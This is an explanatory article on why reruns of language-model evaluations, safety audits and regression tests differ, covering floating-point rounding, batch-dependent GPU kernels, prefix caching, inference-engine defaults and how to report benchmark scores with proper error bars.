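# Bit-level and statistical reproducibility in AI model evaluations, safety audits and regression tests

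## What it means for two runs to agree, and why they often do not

A test of an AI model is reproducible when somebody who runs it again gets the same result. Developers and outside auditors use benchmarks to measure the share of a fixed set of questions that a large language model answers correctly. They use regression tests to check that a change to the model, or to the software around it, has not broken something that used to work. In safety audits, they look for harmful behaviour, sometimes in one particular output and sometimes as a rate over thousands. All three depend on a second run giving a result like the first, but it often does not, even on the same machine with the same prompt and random sampling turned off.

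How much a difference between two runs matters depends on what the runs are for. An engineer hunting a bug may need identical text, while a researcher who reports that a model solves 80% of a set of maths problems only needs to get a score close to 80% again.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A separate program, the decoder, uses these scores to pick a token and appends it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the longer text, and this repeats until the answer ends. Each token therefore becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

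To get from scores to a choice, the software usually turns the scores z into probabilities p with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, controls how randomly a model picks its next token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, uses the example of a toy customer-service agent with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top-scoring token has a probability of 63.7% and the lowest-scoring 1.9%. At 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 86.9%. At 2, the probabilities are more even, with 45.3% for the top token and 7.9% for the lowest.

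The decoder then lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number from a random number generator, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. The generator is a deterministic program started from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, as Hydari and Iqbal show by induction. Their argument depends on two copies of a model computing the same probabilities when they hold the same text. If the copies also make the same draw, they pick the same token and so hold the same text at the next step.

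Setting a seed makes matching outputs more likely but does not guarantee them, and Microsoft promises only a "best effort" at reproducibility. Its documentation page *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* includes an example in which three requests to GPT-4o for a story about the beginning of the universe use the same seed, 42, and a temperature of 0.7. Two of the stories match, while the third diverges from them in its third sentence.

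Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Setting the temperature to zero normally means greedy decoding, which the software handles as a special case because the temperature formula would otherwise divide by zero. If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule picks one, typically the one that comes earlier in the vocabulary. Nothing in the procedure is random, so many people expect identical output when they set the temperature to zero.

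Users can no longer set the temperature to zero on some commercial models. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A developer posted an error message showing the same restriction in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

### Three standards of agreement

"Reproducible" is an incomplete description without a standard and a test for it. Verma (2026) distinguishes three such standards in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on measuring and serving language models.

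Bit-level reproducibility means that a rerun gives exactly the same output, token for token. Engineers need this to trace a bug to the change that caused it, and investigators need it to replay an incident.

Task-level reproducibility allows the wording to change but requires the answer to remain correct, safe or useful, within a limit the tester has set in advance. The appropriate test is a paired comparison, in which the tester runs the old and new set-ups on the same items and counts how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Both counts matter, because losing ten correct answers and gaining ten others leaves the total score unchanged. A limit chosen after seeing the results means little, which is why Verma wants the acceptance criteria written down before the run.

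Statistical reproducibility requires the aggregate scores from repeated runs to agree within a stated margin of error, though individual answers may change. The test is to repeat the run and check whether the new score falls within that margin. This is the natural standard for a published benchmark result, and the only sensible one when the evaluation deliberately samples at random.

A bit-level match implies the other two kinds of agreement, as long as the scoring procedure is repeatable, since identical texts then get identical marks. The reverse is not true, because two runs can both score 80% without sharing a single answer word for word.

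The bit-level standard also has a stricter form, which requires the numbers inside the model to match as well as the tokens. Greedy decoding keeps the highest-scoring token and discards the scores, so matching text is poor evidence that the numbers matched. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy runs of the same models on different hardware and batch settings, and found that the probabilities can differ while the tokens still agree. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often this happens in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model scored the next token at 32,640 positions in fixed texts, with each text processed alone and then again in a group of 32. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the gap between the two highest scores changed at about half the positions, while the highest-scoring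 token changed at 320, or 1% of all positions.

Most evaluators can accept numbers that differ between runs. Developers who train a model on its own outputs sometimes cannot, because their method assumes that the training software and the text-generating software assign the same probabilities to the same text. Anyone who needs identical numbers also has to specify where they must be identical. In one of its software libraries, NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) run a large share of these models, distinguishes between results that are not guaranteed to repeat, results that repeat on one GPU, and results that repeat from one GPU to another.

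None of these standards measures correctness. A model can repeat the same wrong answer every time, or give two correct answers in different words. In an extreme example from Verma, the model Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when it used greedy decoding with a limit of eight tokens per answer, because the limit cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. A team could reproduce the 0.08% score exactly and learn almost nothing about the model's mathematical ability. Greedy decoding can also make text repetitive, because it always picks the locally most likely token.

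### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

Greedy decoding involves no chance, but scores can still differ between runs because of how computers store numbers. A format such as bfloat16 keeps only a few significant digits. Between 1 and 2 its values are 0.0078 apart, so the hardware must round any number between 1 and 1.0078 up or down.

Take three numbers that Yuan and colleagues use as an illustration: a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1.

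- (a + b) + c: the two small numbers make 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is past the halfway mark of 1.0039, so the result rounds up to 1.0078.
- a + (b + c): here 0.0027 + 1 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which again rounds down to 1.

The same three numbers give different sums when added in a different order. In the first calculation, the small numbers were added together first, so their total was large enough to affect the result. In the second, each was added to the large number separately and lost to rounding. Mathematicians say that addition in such formats is not associative. A 32-bit format has a much finer grid and so makes much smaller errors, but its sums can also depend on order, as Yuan and colleagues show with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

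A language model computes an enormous number of long sums for every token it produces, and the terms of a longer sum can be added in more orders. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines shuffled and added eight numbers 10,000 times. The true total is zero, but they got 102 different totals.

### From a busy server to a different sentence

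Rounding can make two runs differ when the order of addition changes, but it does not explain why that order would change when the model, prompt and software stay the same.

Thinking Machines' answer is that a server rarely computes one request by itself. Processing many requests together uses the hardware far more efficiently, so the inference engine (software such as vLLM or SGLang that runs a trained model) groups current requests into a batch. The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish, and its size depends on how busy the server is.

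The batch size in turn affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, and the programs that run on it, called kernels, divide the work among them. When the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums. Doing the same with a small batch would leave cores idle, so an efficient kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the order of addition. Kernels may also switch to a different hardware instruction for small batches, one that adds numbers in a different order. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making inference deterministic, also attributes the variation to changing batches combined with order-sensitive addition.

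A computation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on what else is in its batch. Ordinary kernels lack this property. Thinking Machines showed this with a single matrix multiplication, computing the first row alone and then together with 2,047 others. The two results for that row differed, although mathematically the other rows do not affect it.

Prefix caching, in which an engine reuses stored computation for the opening part of a prompt it has seen before, can also change the order of addition within a single request. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are cached while 48 are new. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it processes all 128 tokens together, it needs only four blocks, so the additions happen in a different order.

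Most of these disturbances don't change which token is chosen, because the leading token usually wins by a wide margin. They can change it when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs in bfloat16. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the decoder chose "have". The first run's lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a gap of only about 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest change bfloat16 could register in the gap, on their model, was 0.0625, so two changes of that size are enough to erase the lead.

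In a run with float16, a finer 16-bit format, putting texts into a batch of 32 changed 62 of the 32,640 tokens. All 62 were at positions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3% of all positions had scores that close.

After a flip, the runs differ mainly because the model is computing scores for different inputs, rather than because of rounding. One run continues a text that contains "know" and the other a text that contains "have", so the answers can diverge in wording, length, and sometimes conclusion. A long answer has more near-ties than a short one, and so more chances to diverge.

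### Thread timing or batch size?

For years, the usual explanation for this variation was instead that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each adds its contribution to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which threads finish first. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to thread scheduling. On this account, the variation comes from randomness in the hardware, and a user could do little about it short of changing the chip.

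Researchers at Thinking Machines think that races between threads are mostly not the reason language models on a server give varying answers. Such a race requires an atomic add, an operation that guarantees every value is added but not in what order. The forward pass, the computation that turns a text into scores, typically contains no atomic adds, because library authors long ago found ways to add in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. As a check, the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched the reference to the last bit. By this reasoning, a server that received the same requests in the same batches would return exactly the same answers. But no user controls what other users send, so the load on the server, and any result that depends on it, is random from each user's point of view.

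Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty supply independent support. Before testing a text in a batch they ran it alone twice, and in every valid experiment the two solo runs agreed on all tokens. Moreover, the disturbances follow the shape of the computation in a way that a race between threads would hardly produce. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the kernel library uses one and the same order for all three. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the score gap at more than half the positions and a batch of 32 changed it nowhere. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. (Somebody who happened to test only at that length would conclude that the problem does not exist.)

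Thread timing does matter outside the standard forward pass, which is all that Thinking Machines' claim covers. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility*, a page on its mathematics library, warns that some routines may give slightly different results from run to run on the same inputs. Thinking Machines acknowledge that some GPU kernels do too, including one commonly used for training. The measurements of Yuan and colleagues don't contradict the claim, even if their remarks about threads do. The researchers varied the batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs, each of which can change the order of addition without any race between threads.

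The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that compared whole answers. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, at temperature zero, and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

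That fork can account for only a small part of the variety. The eight runs that did not choose Queens produced at most eight different texts, so at least 72 of the 80 came from the 992 runs that did, which diverged at later near-ties. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which are slower, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is evidence against thread timing as the main cause, because making the kernels add the same way at every batch size would not have removed differences caused by thread timing.

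One prompt is not enough to show how often such forks happen in general, and smaller tests have found far fewer. Verma ran a single prompt on Qwen3-8B by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 produced text that differed from the solo answer, starting at token 58. In five later repetitions of the sweep, the model wrote the same text throughout.

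Batch-invariant kernels remove the influence of server load, but only within one installation. According to *Reproducibility*, a page of vLLM's documentation, the engine does not give reproducible results by default, for performance reasons, and batch invariance is the only way to get them on a live server. Even then, the guarantee holds only for the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. An evaluator who switches to another type of GPU or updates vLLM may get different text because the numbers are added in a different order.

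## Measuring how much an unchanged evaluation varies

Suppose a team moves its evaluation to a different type of GPU and the score drops by one point. The team cannot tell whether the new GPU is responsible until it knows how much the score varies when nothing changes. It can measure this with a rerun control, which means running the unchanged set-up several times and comparing the results.

### The procedure

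1. Fix the model, prompts, software versions, hardware and settings, and run the whole benchmark several times. Two runs are the minimum, and five give a rough idea of the spread. Keep the full text of every answer, because the scores alone hide most of the changes.
2. Compare the runs question by question and record how much they differ.
3. Change one thing, such as the batch size, the type or number of GPUs, the inference engine, prefix caching, or the software that computes attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones). Run the same questions and compare the answers with those from the original set-up.
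4. Attribute to the change only the difference that exceeds what the reruns showed. Restore the original setting before changing anything else.

Each comparison of two runs should produce four measurements. Text divergence is the share of prompts on which the runs produce different text. The position of the first differing token shows how early the answers diverge. The net score change is the figure most people look at. The table of changed answers gives the two counts that determine it, the number of answers that went from right to wrong and the number that went from wrong to right.

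Before trusting that table, an evaluator should check the program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026), a study of prefix caching, describes a scorer that accepted only the answer format the prompt had asked for. It marked 13 to 37% of responses wrong for their formatting alone, which inflated the number of changed answers about fourfold. Because Patodiya had kept the full responses, rescoring them required no new runs.

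### How much unchanged set-ups vary

Results from published rerun controls vary so widely that none can replace an evaluator's own. Verma reran Qwen3-8B five times on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the text differed on 0.86% of prompts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty reasoning, reports that greedy decoding on a single GPU gave byte-identical output only about 47% of the time.

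The task accounts for some of this range. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of systems that rewrite their own instructions, reports repeated scores for the same starting instruction. On two classification tasks, where the answer is a short label, at most 1.5% of answers changed between right and wrong from one run to another. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, which produces more near-ties, up to 9.8% changed, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%.

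Server load also affects how much results vary. On one of the classification tasks, no answers changed in the early runs, but 1.2% changed in later runs under heavier and more varied load. A control run overnight on an idle server may therefore understate the variation in an evaluation run on a busy shared server.

Detailed statistics can vary more than the overall score. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran models on 6,596 rewordings of 902 GSM8K questions to estimate how reliably each model could answer each question across different phrasings. For Qwen3-8B, 2.2% of the individual results changed between two greedy runs, but the estimate changed for 11.6% of the questions, because each estimate rests on only a few rewordings. Overall accuracy did not shift systematically. One model was left out of this control because its original answers came from a different version of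 the inference software, so a rerun would have mixed the effect of the software change with ordinary variation between runs.

A control is useful only if it limits the conclusions people draw. For example, in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), 385 of 388 items gave the same result after a software restart, a difference of 0.77%. The paper treats that difference as the noise floor and bases no verdict on a smaller margin.

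Reruns can match exactly even when a model's outputs for the same task vary within a run. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a rerun reproduced all 80 of an agent's action sequences exactly, even with a different GPU driver. Yet only 100 of 180 pairs of outputs for the same task matched within the original runs. The paper suggests that the output may depend on a prompt's position in the run. A rerun in the same order would repeat any such effect without revealing it, so it makes sense to shuffle the questions in at least one rerun.

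### Changing the hardware and batch size

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size can change a score. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on all 12 combinations of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

Accuracy varied most on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. In bfloat16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. In FP32, the 32-bit format, accuracy stayed the same across configurations for all four models.

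The share of heads in n flips of a fair coin has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), which is 9.1 percentage points for 30 flips. The model's score therefore varied about as much as if a separate coin flip had decided each question in each configuration.

Problems that the model always or never solves add nothing to the variation, so 9.1 points is the most one would expect from independent changes on 30 questions. The measured 9.15 is probably on the high side, since 12 runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and it does not mean that the model was guessing. The standard deviation was 13.47 points across the three runs on four L40S GPUs and 3.33 across the three on two L40S GPUs. The other reasoning model varied by 4.60 points overall and the two ordinary models by less than 2.

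The same DeepSeek model was much steadier on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, where its standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points. Its wording was hardly steadier at all. At least one of the 12 answers differed from the others on 99.6% of the MATH500 problems and on all 30 AIME problems, and the first difference came on average at token 65 and token 46 respectively. (These shares are higher than a comparison of two runs would give, because 12 answers have more chances to differ.)

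The number of questions explains much of the difference in scores. If each answer were a coin flip, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points on 500 questions, a quarter of what it would be on 30. The rest of the difference probably reflects difficulty, since a model gets the same result every time on problems that are easy for it.

Yuan and colleagues also found no clear pattern in accuracy when they separated the effects of batch size, GPU type and GPU count. They learned more by measuring how much the probability of the most likely token varied before the outputs diverged. This variation was usually slightly smaller with larger batches and slightly larger on the A100 than on the L40S. Using four GPUs instead of two tended to increase it on the L40S but often reduced it on the A100. An evaluator who wants to find the source of a difference should therefore save token probabilities if the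 engine provides them, and use the score to judge whether the difference matters.

### Changing the engine

Changing the inference engine can move a score further, often for reasons unrelated to rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five models on four benchmarks, with the same weights, GPU and greedy decoding on every engine. They processed one request at a time and repeated each test with 12 seeds.

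DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the widest spread, 16.6 percentage points on GSM8K. The table gives its accuracy on each engine and the effect of correcting each of two hidden settings separately.

| Engine | Accuracy as installed | Without the added start marker | Without the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | – | – |
| vLLM | 78.32% | – | – |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | – | – |
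| SGLang | 78.24% | – | – |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | – |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |

Ollama and LMDeploy both added a start-of-sequence marker to already formatted prompts. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared and so can disrupt a long calculation. Removing the marker brought LMDeploy within a quarter of a point of the reference. On Ollama, the two corrections raised accuracy by 7.35 and 11.67 points. These gains add up to more than the original gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

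A rerun control would have missed all of this, because each engine's score on this test was the same with all 12 seeds. Reruns measure how much a set-up varies, so they can't reveal a wrong setting that applies to every run.

The engines without these defaults better show how much numerical differences contribute. On GSM8K, transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and SGLang were within 0.23 points of one another, or three questions out of 1,319. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, the same four ranged from 31.31% to 33.84%, a gap of five questions. Pape and colleagues also switched off individual optimisations and found that none consistently raised or lowered scores. For example, disabling prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points on Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp.

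Individual answers changed more often than the scores suggest. On GSM8K, Ollama's final answer differed from the reference on 27.37% of questions, or more than 360, while its accuracy was 16.6 points lower. At least 16.6% of the questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and at most 5.4% from wrong to right. This imbalance strongly suggests that something other than rounding contributed to the changes.

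Engine choice rarely changed the order of the models, which matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where Qwen3-4B trailed the DeepSeek model by one question (35.35% to 35.86%) after leading it by five on the reference (35.86% to 33.33%).

LMDeploy chose arbitrarily between tokens with exactly equal scores. When Pape and colleagues patched it to follow the reference's fixed tie-breaking rule, the DeepSeek model's score fell to 32.32% and Qwen3-4B's to 34.85%, which restored the original order.

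The effect extends to safety tests. On JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to produce harmful content, the success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines.

### Changing the attention software or the cache

Changing a setting within a single engine can also alter the text of most answers. Verma switched vLLM between FlashAttention and FlashInfer, two libraries that compute the same attention operation with different kernels. On 256 GSM8K prompts, the switch changed 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers, 43% of Mistral-7B's and 39% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Only 0.86% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed in the rerun control, so ordinary variation can't explain its 55%.

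Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a net gain of six questions. This gain is hard to interpret without a table of changed answers, which Verma did not report for this experiment. If six answers changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong, FlashInfer might be better for this model. If 20 changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, the gain would look like chance.

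To measure the effect of prefix caching, Verma ran three models on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions, with caching off and then on. Caching changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers, but mean accuracy changed by only −0.1 points for Qwen3-8B, +0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. The change for Llama was smaller than its 1.4-point standard deviation between question sets.

For Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of all answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. Over the 1,000 questions, that gives the following table:

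| | Right with caching | Wrong with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Right without caching | unchanged | 15 |
| Wrong without caching | 14 | unchanged |

The net change is 14 − 15 = −1 question, or −0.1 percentage points. The text changed on about 469 questions, but the mark changed on only 29 of them (6%).

With caching switched on, Qwen3-8B no longer made 14 of its earlier mistakes but made 15 new ones. These nearly equal counts give no reason to think that caching makes the model better or worse at these problems, even though it changed which ones the model got wrong.

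### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that works in steps, calling software tools and reading the results before deciding what to do next. One changed token can alter a tool call, which changes the result the model reads and therefore everything that follows.

Patodiya measured this with 80 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model operates simulated software. Each task took about ten requests. To exclude other causes, Patodiya used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and recorded probability across ten combinations of engine, model and number format.

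For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, turning caching on changed 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with four-bit weights, which many people use to save memory. These figures come from a single ordering of the tasks, but ten random orderings gave similar averages of 37.4% and 82.5%.

Coarser weights could have this effect by producing more near-ties between tokens or by increasing the numerical disturbance that caching causes. Patodiya's measurements favour the second explanation. Going from 16-bit to three-bit weights made near-ties only about 1.2 times as common but increased caching's effect on the gap between the top two scores 4.9-fold. When Patodiya converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them with the ordinary 16-bit kernels, caching changed only 33.4% of episodes. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from llama.cpp's arithmetic for four-bit weights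 rather than from the weights' lower precision.

The number of steps in an episode also matters. With 16-bit weights, caching changed 3.5% of the answers to single GSM8K questions. If each of ten independent requests had that chance of changing, at least one would change in about 30% of episodes (1 − 0.965¹⁰), not far from the 37.4% that Patodiya observed.

A changed episode is not necessarily worse. The models solved only 1.2 to 18.8% of the agent tasks, too few for Patodiya to tell whether caching affected success. The GSM8K results were clearer. Across five combinations of model and number format, caching changed the marks on 20 answers, 13 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, a split that chance could easily produce.

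The study also shows that stored computation can distort a rerun control. By default, llama.cpp keeps an additional store of earlier conversations, so a second run can start with computation that the first one lacked. With four-bit weights and caching on, two consecutive runs differed in 38.8% of episodes when this store was active and in 1.2% when it was disabled. A control should therefore start each run from the same cache state, most simply by restarting the server. If the real evaluation will use a server that has already handled other traffic, the evaluator should also measure variation under those conditions.

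The best evidence for the effect on agents' scores comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran agents ten times per configuration on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. One agent solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best.

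*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation and sometimes increased it. Even at zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points in some configurations. Many published improvements are only two or three points, so a single run per agent cannot reliably establish them.

### When the variation reaches the score

Changed wording affects a score only when it changes marks, and the gains and losses may cancel. If c marks change, and each is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the net change is typically about √c questions. On a benchmark of n questions, this moves the score by about √c / n.

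In Verma's Qwen3-8B experiment, 29 changed marks would typically produce a net change of 5.4 questions in 1,000, or about half a percentage point. An evaluator can ignore a change of that size when comparing two models that are ten points apart, but not when they are half a point apart.

The same share of changed marks moves the score much more on a small benchmark. If a fifth of the marks change on a 30-question test, the typical net change across those six questions is 2.4, which moves the score by 8 points. On a 1,000-question test, the score typically moves by 1.4 points. This is why the score could be volatile on AIME'24 and fairly steady on MATH500 even though nearly all the texts diverged.

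Changes in individual answers do not cancel out when most of them go in the same direction. Ollama's hidden settings would have lowered the DeepSeek model's score however many similar questions Pape and colleagues had added, and averaging more runs would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong score. When far more answers go from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the evaluator should look for a difference in the prompt, the decoding settings or the answer extraction before rerunning the evaluation.

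## Reporting and comparing benchmark scores from repeated runs

A rerun control covers only the questions in the benchmark, but most published claims are broader. A developer who reports that a model solves 62% of a set of maths problems wants readers to judge its ability at maths, but another set of equally good problems would have given a somewhat different score.

A benchmark score is a claim about how often a model is right, so statistical reproducibility is the right standard for it. A bit-identical rerun gives no information about how often the model would be right on other questions, or on another attempt at the same ones. Most outsiders could not produce an identical rerun without the developer's hardware and exact software versions. They can run the test themselves, but they can judge whether their score agrees with the developer's only if the developer has published a margin of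 error.

### Data noise and prediction noise

That margin is usually based on the standard error, the standard deviation a score would have over many hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For each question, the model has some probability x of answering correctly. A single attempt earns a mark of 1 or 0, which varies around x with variance σ² = x(1 − x). If the model answers n questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

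Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

and the standard error is the square root of that. Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[σ²] is the variance of the marks on a single question, averaged over the questions.

The noise in a benchmark score has two parts, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions were sampled for the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Collecting more answers per question reduces only prediction noise, while adding questions reduces both.

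Two tests with the same average score can differ considerably in how much results vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. *New Report*, an announcement of work on evaluation statistics by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems varied less between attempts but more between questions. Repeating each question would therefore make the logic score more precise to a greater extent than the table score.

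An evaluator can estimate both parts from the marks. If p̂ is the share of a question's K answers that were correct, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) over all questions estimates E[σ²]. Subtracting 1/K of that estimate from the variance of p̂ between questions estimates Var(x). This requires at least two answers per question, because an evaluator can't tell from one answer whether the model would have answered differently on another run.

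### Which questions the score stands for

The formula includes both kinds of noise, but some claims need only one. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind that could have been included.

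For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions is not a source of error, so the standard error is √(E[σ²] / (nK)) and falls towards zero as K grows. For generalized accuracy, the whole formula applies, and an equivalent shortcut is to average the K marks for each question, take the standard deviation of those n averages, and divide it by √n.

Wang thinks that people usually care about the ability behind a benchmark score rather than performance on the exact questions. The exceptions are when the questions matter in themselves, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a list of important open problems in mathematics. Wang gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, with no variation between attempts, and get 50 and 52 right. The number right has a standard deviation of 5 across different samples of 100 questions, so a lead of two is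 weak evidence that the second model is better, however often somebody repeats the same test.

A common shortcut is to run the benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the scores. This measures only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same questions. It is the right margin of error for a claim about those exact questions, but too small for any broader claim.

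### A worked example with 200 questions

Miller works through a case in which x, the model's probability of answering a question correctly, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then Var(x) = 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one answer per question, the variance of the mean score is (1/12 + 1/6)/n = 0.25/n, where n is the number of questions. For 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. With four answers per question, it falls to √((1/12 + 1/24)/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points.

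| Answers per question | Standard error, these exact questions | Standard error, questions like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 2, sampled | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4, sampled | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Very many, sampled | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1, greedy, every rerun identical | 0 | 3.5 |

The middle column applies when a second laboratory reruns the same model on the same questions. Each laboratory's score has its own prediction noise, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times the figure in the table. With one sampled answer per question, a gap of up to 8 points (1.96 × √2 × 2.9) between the two scores is no reason to suspect a problem. Four answers per question would halve that to 4 points. If the second laboratory wrote 200 new questions of the same kind, the right-hand column applies, and the expected gap could be as large as almost 10 points with one answer per question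 or 7 with four.

In the right-hand column, going from one answer to four halves the variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it, because the other third is data noise. Miller recommends raising K until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x).

That advice takes the number of questions as given. If new questions cost nothing, repetition is a poor use of a fixed budget. In the example, 800 answers spent on 800 different questions give a standard error of 1.8 points, while 800 answers spent on 200 questions give 2.5. Good questions do cost something, however, especially if somebody has to write them, check them and keep them out of training data. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of answers per question when a new question costs c_q and one more answer costs c_a:

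K* = √((E[σ²] / Var(x)) × (c_q / c_a))

In Miller's example the first ratio is 2, so four answers per question would be right if writing a question cost as much as generating eight answers. Precision changes little near the best number of answers, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. Zhou and colleagues also found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the two kinds of noise, and they recommend a pilot of that size before doing more runs. Statistical modelling can extract more information from a few trials. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a model, fitted to five trials per task, whose estimates tracked a reference based on 80.

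### Why temperature zero does not remove the uncertainty

Miller advises against using greedy decoding to get rid of prediction noise, for the reason shown in the last row of the table.

Suppose a model answers each question on a true-or-false test with a single token, and x, its probability of answering a question correctly, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so a question it got right 60% of the time is now always right, and one it got right 40% of the time is always wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4, because x is now either 0 or 1 for every question. The standard error for 200 questions is therefore √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points, the same as with one sampled answer per question at temperature 1. The 95% margin of error for the model's ability on questions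 like these is about 7 points in each direction, so an evaluator who reported a margin of zero because five reruns were identical would be wrong.

Sampling four answers would have reduced the standard error to 2.5 points. With greedy decoding, repeated runs don't reduce it, because all the remaining variation is data noise.

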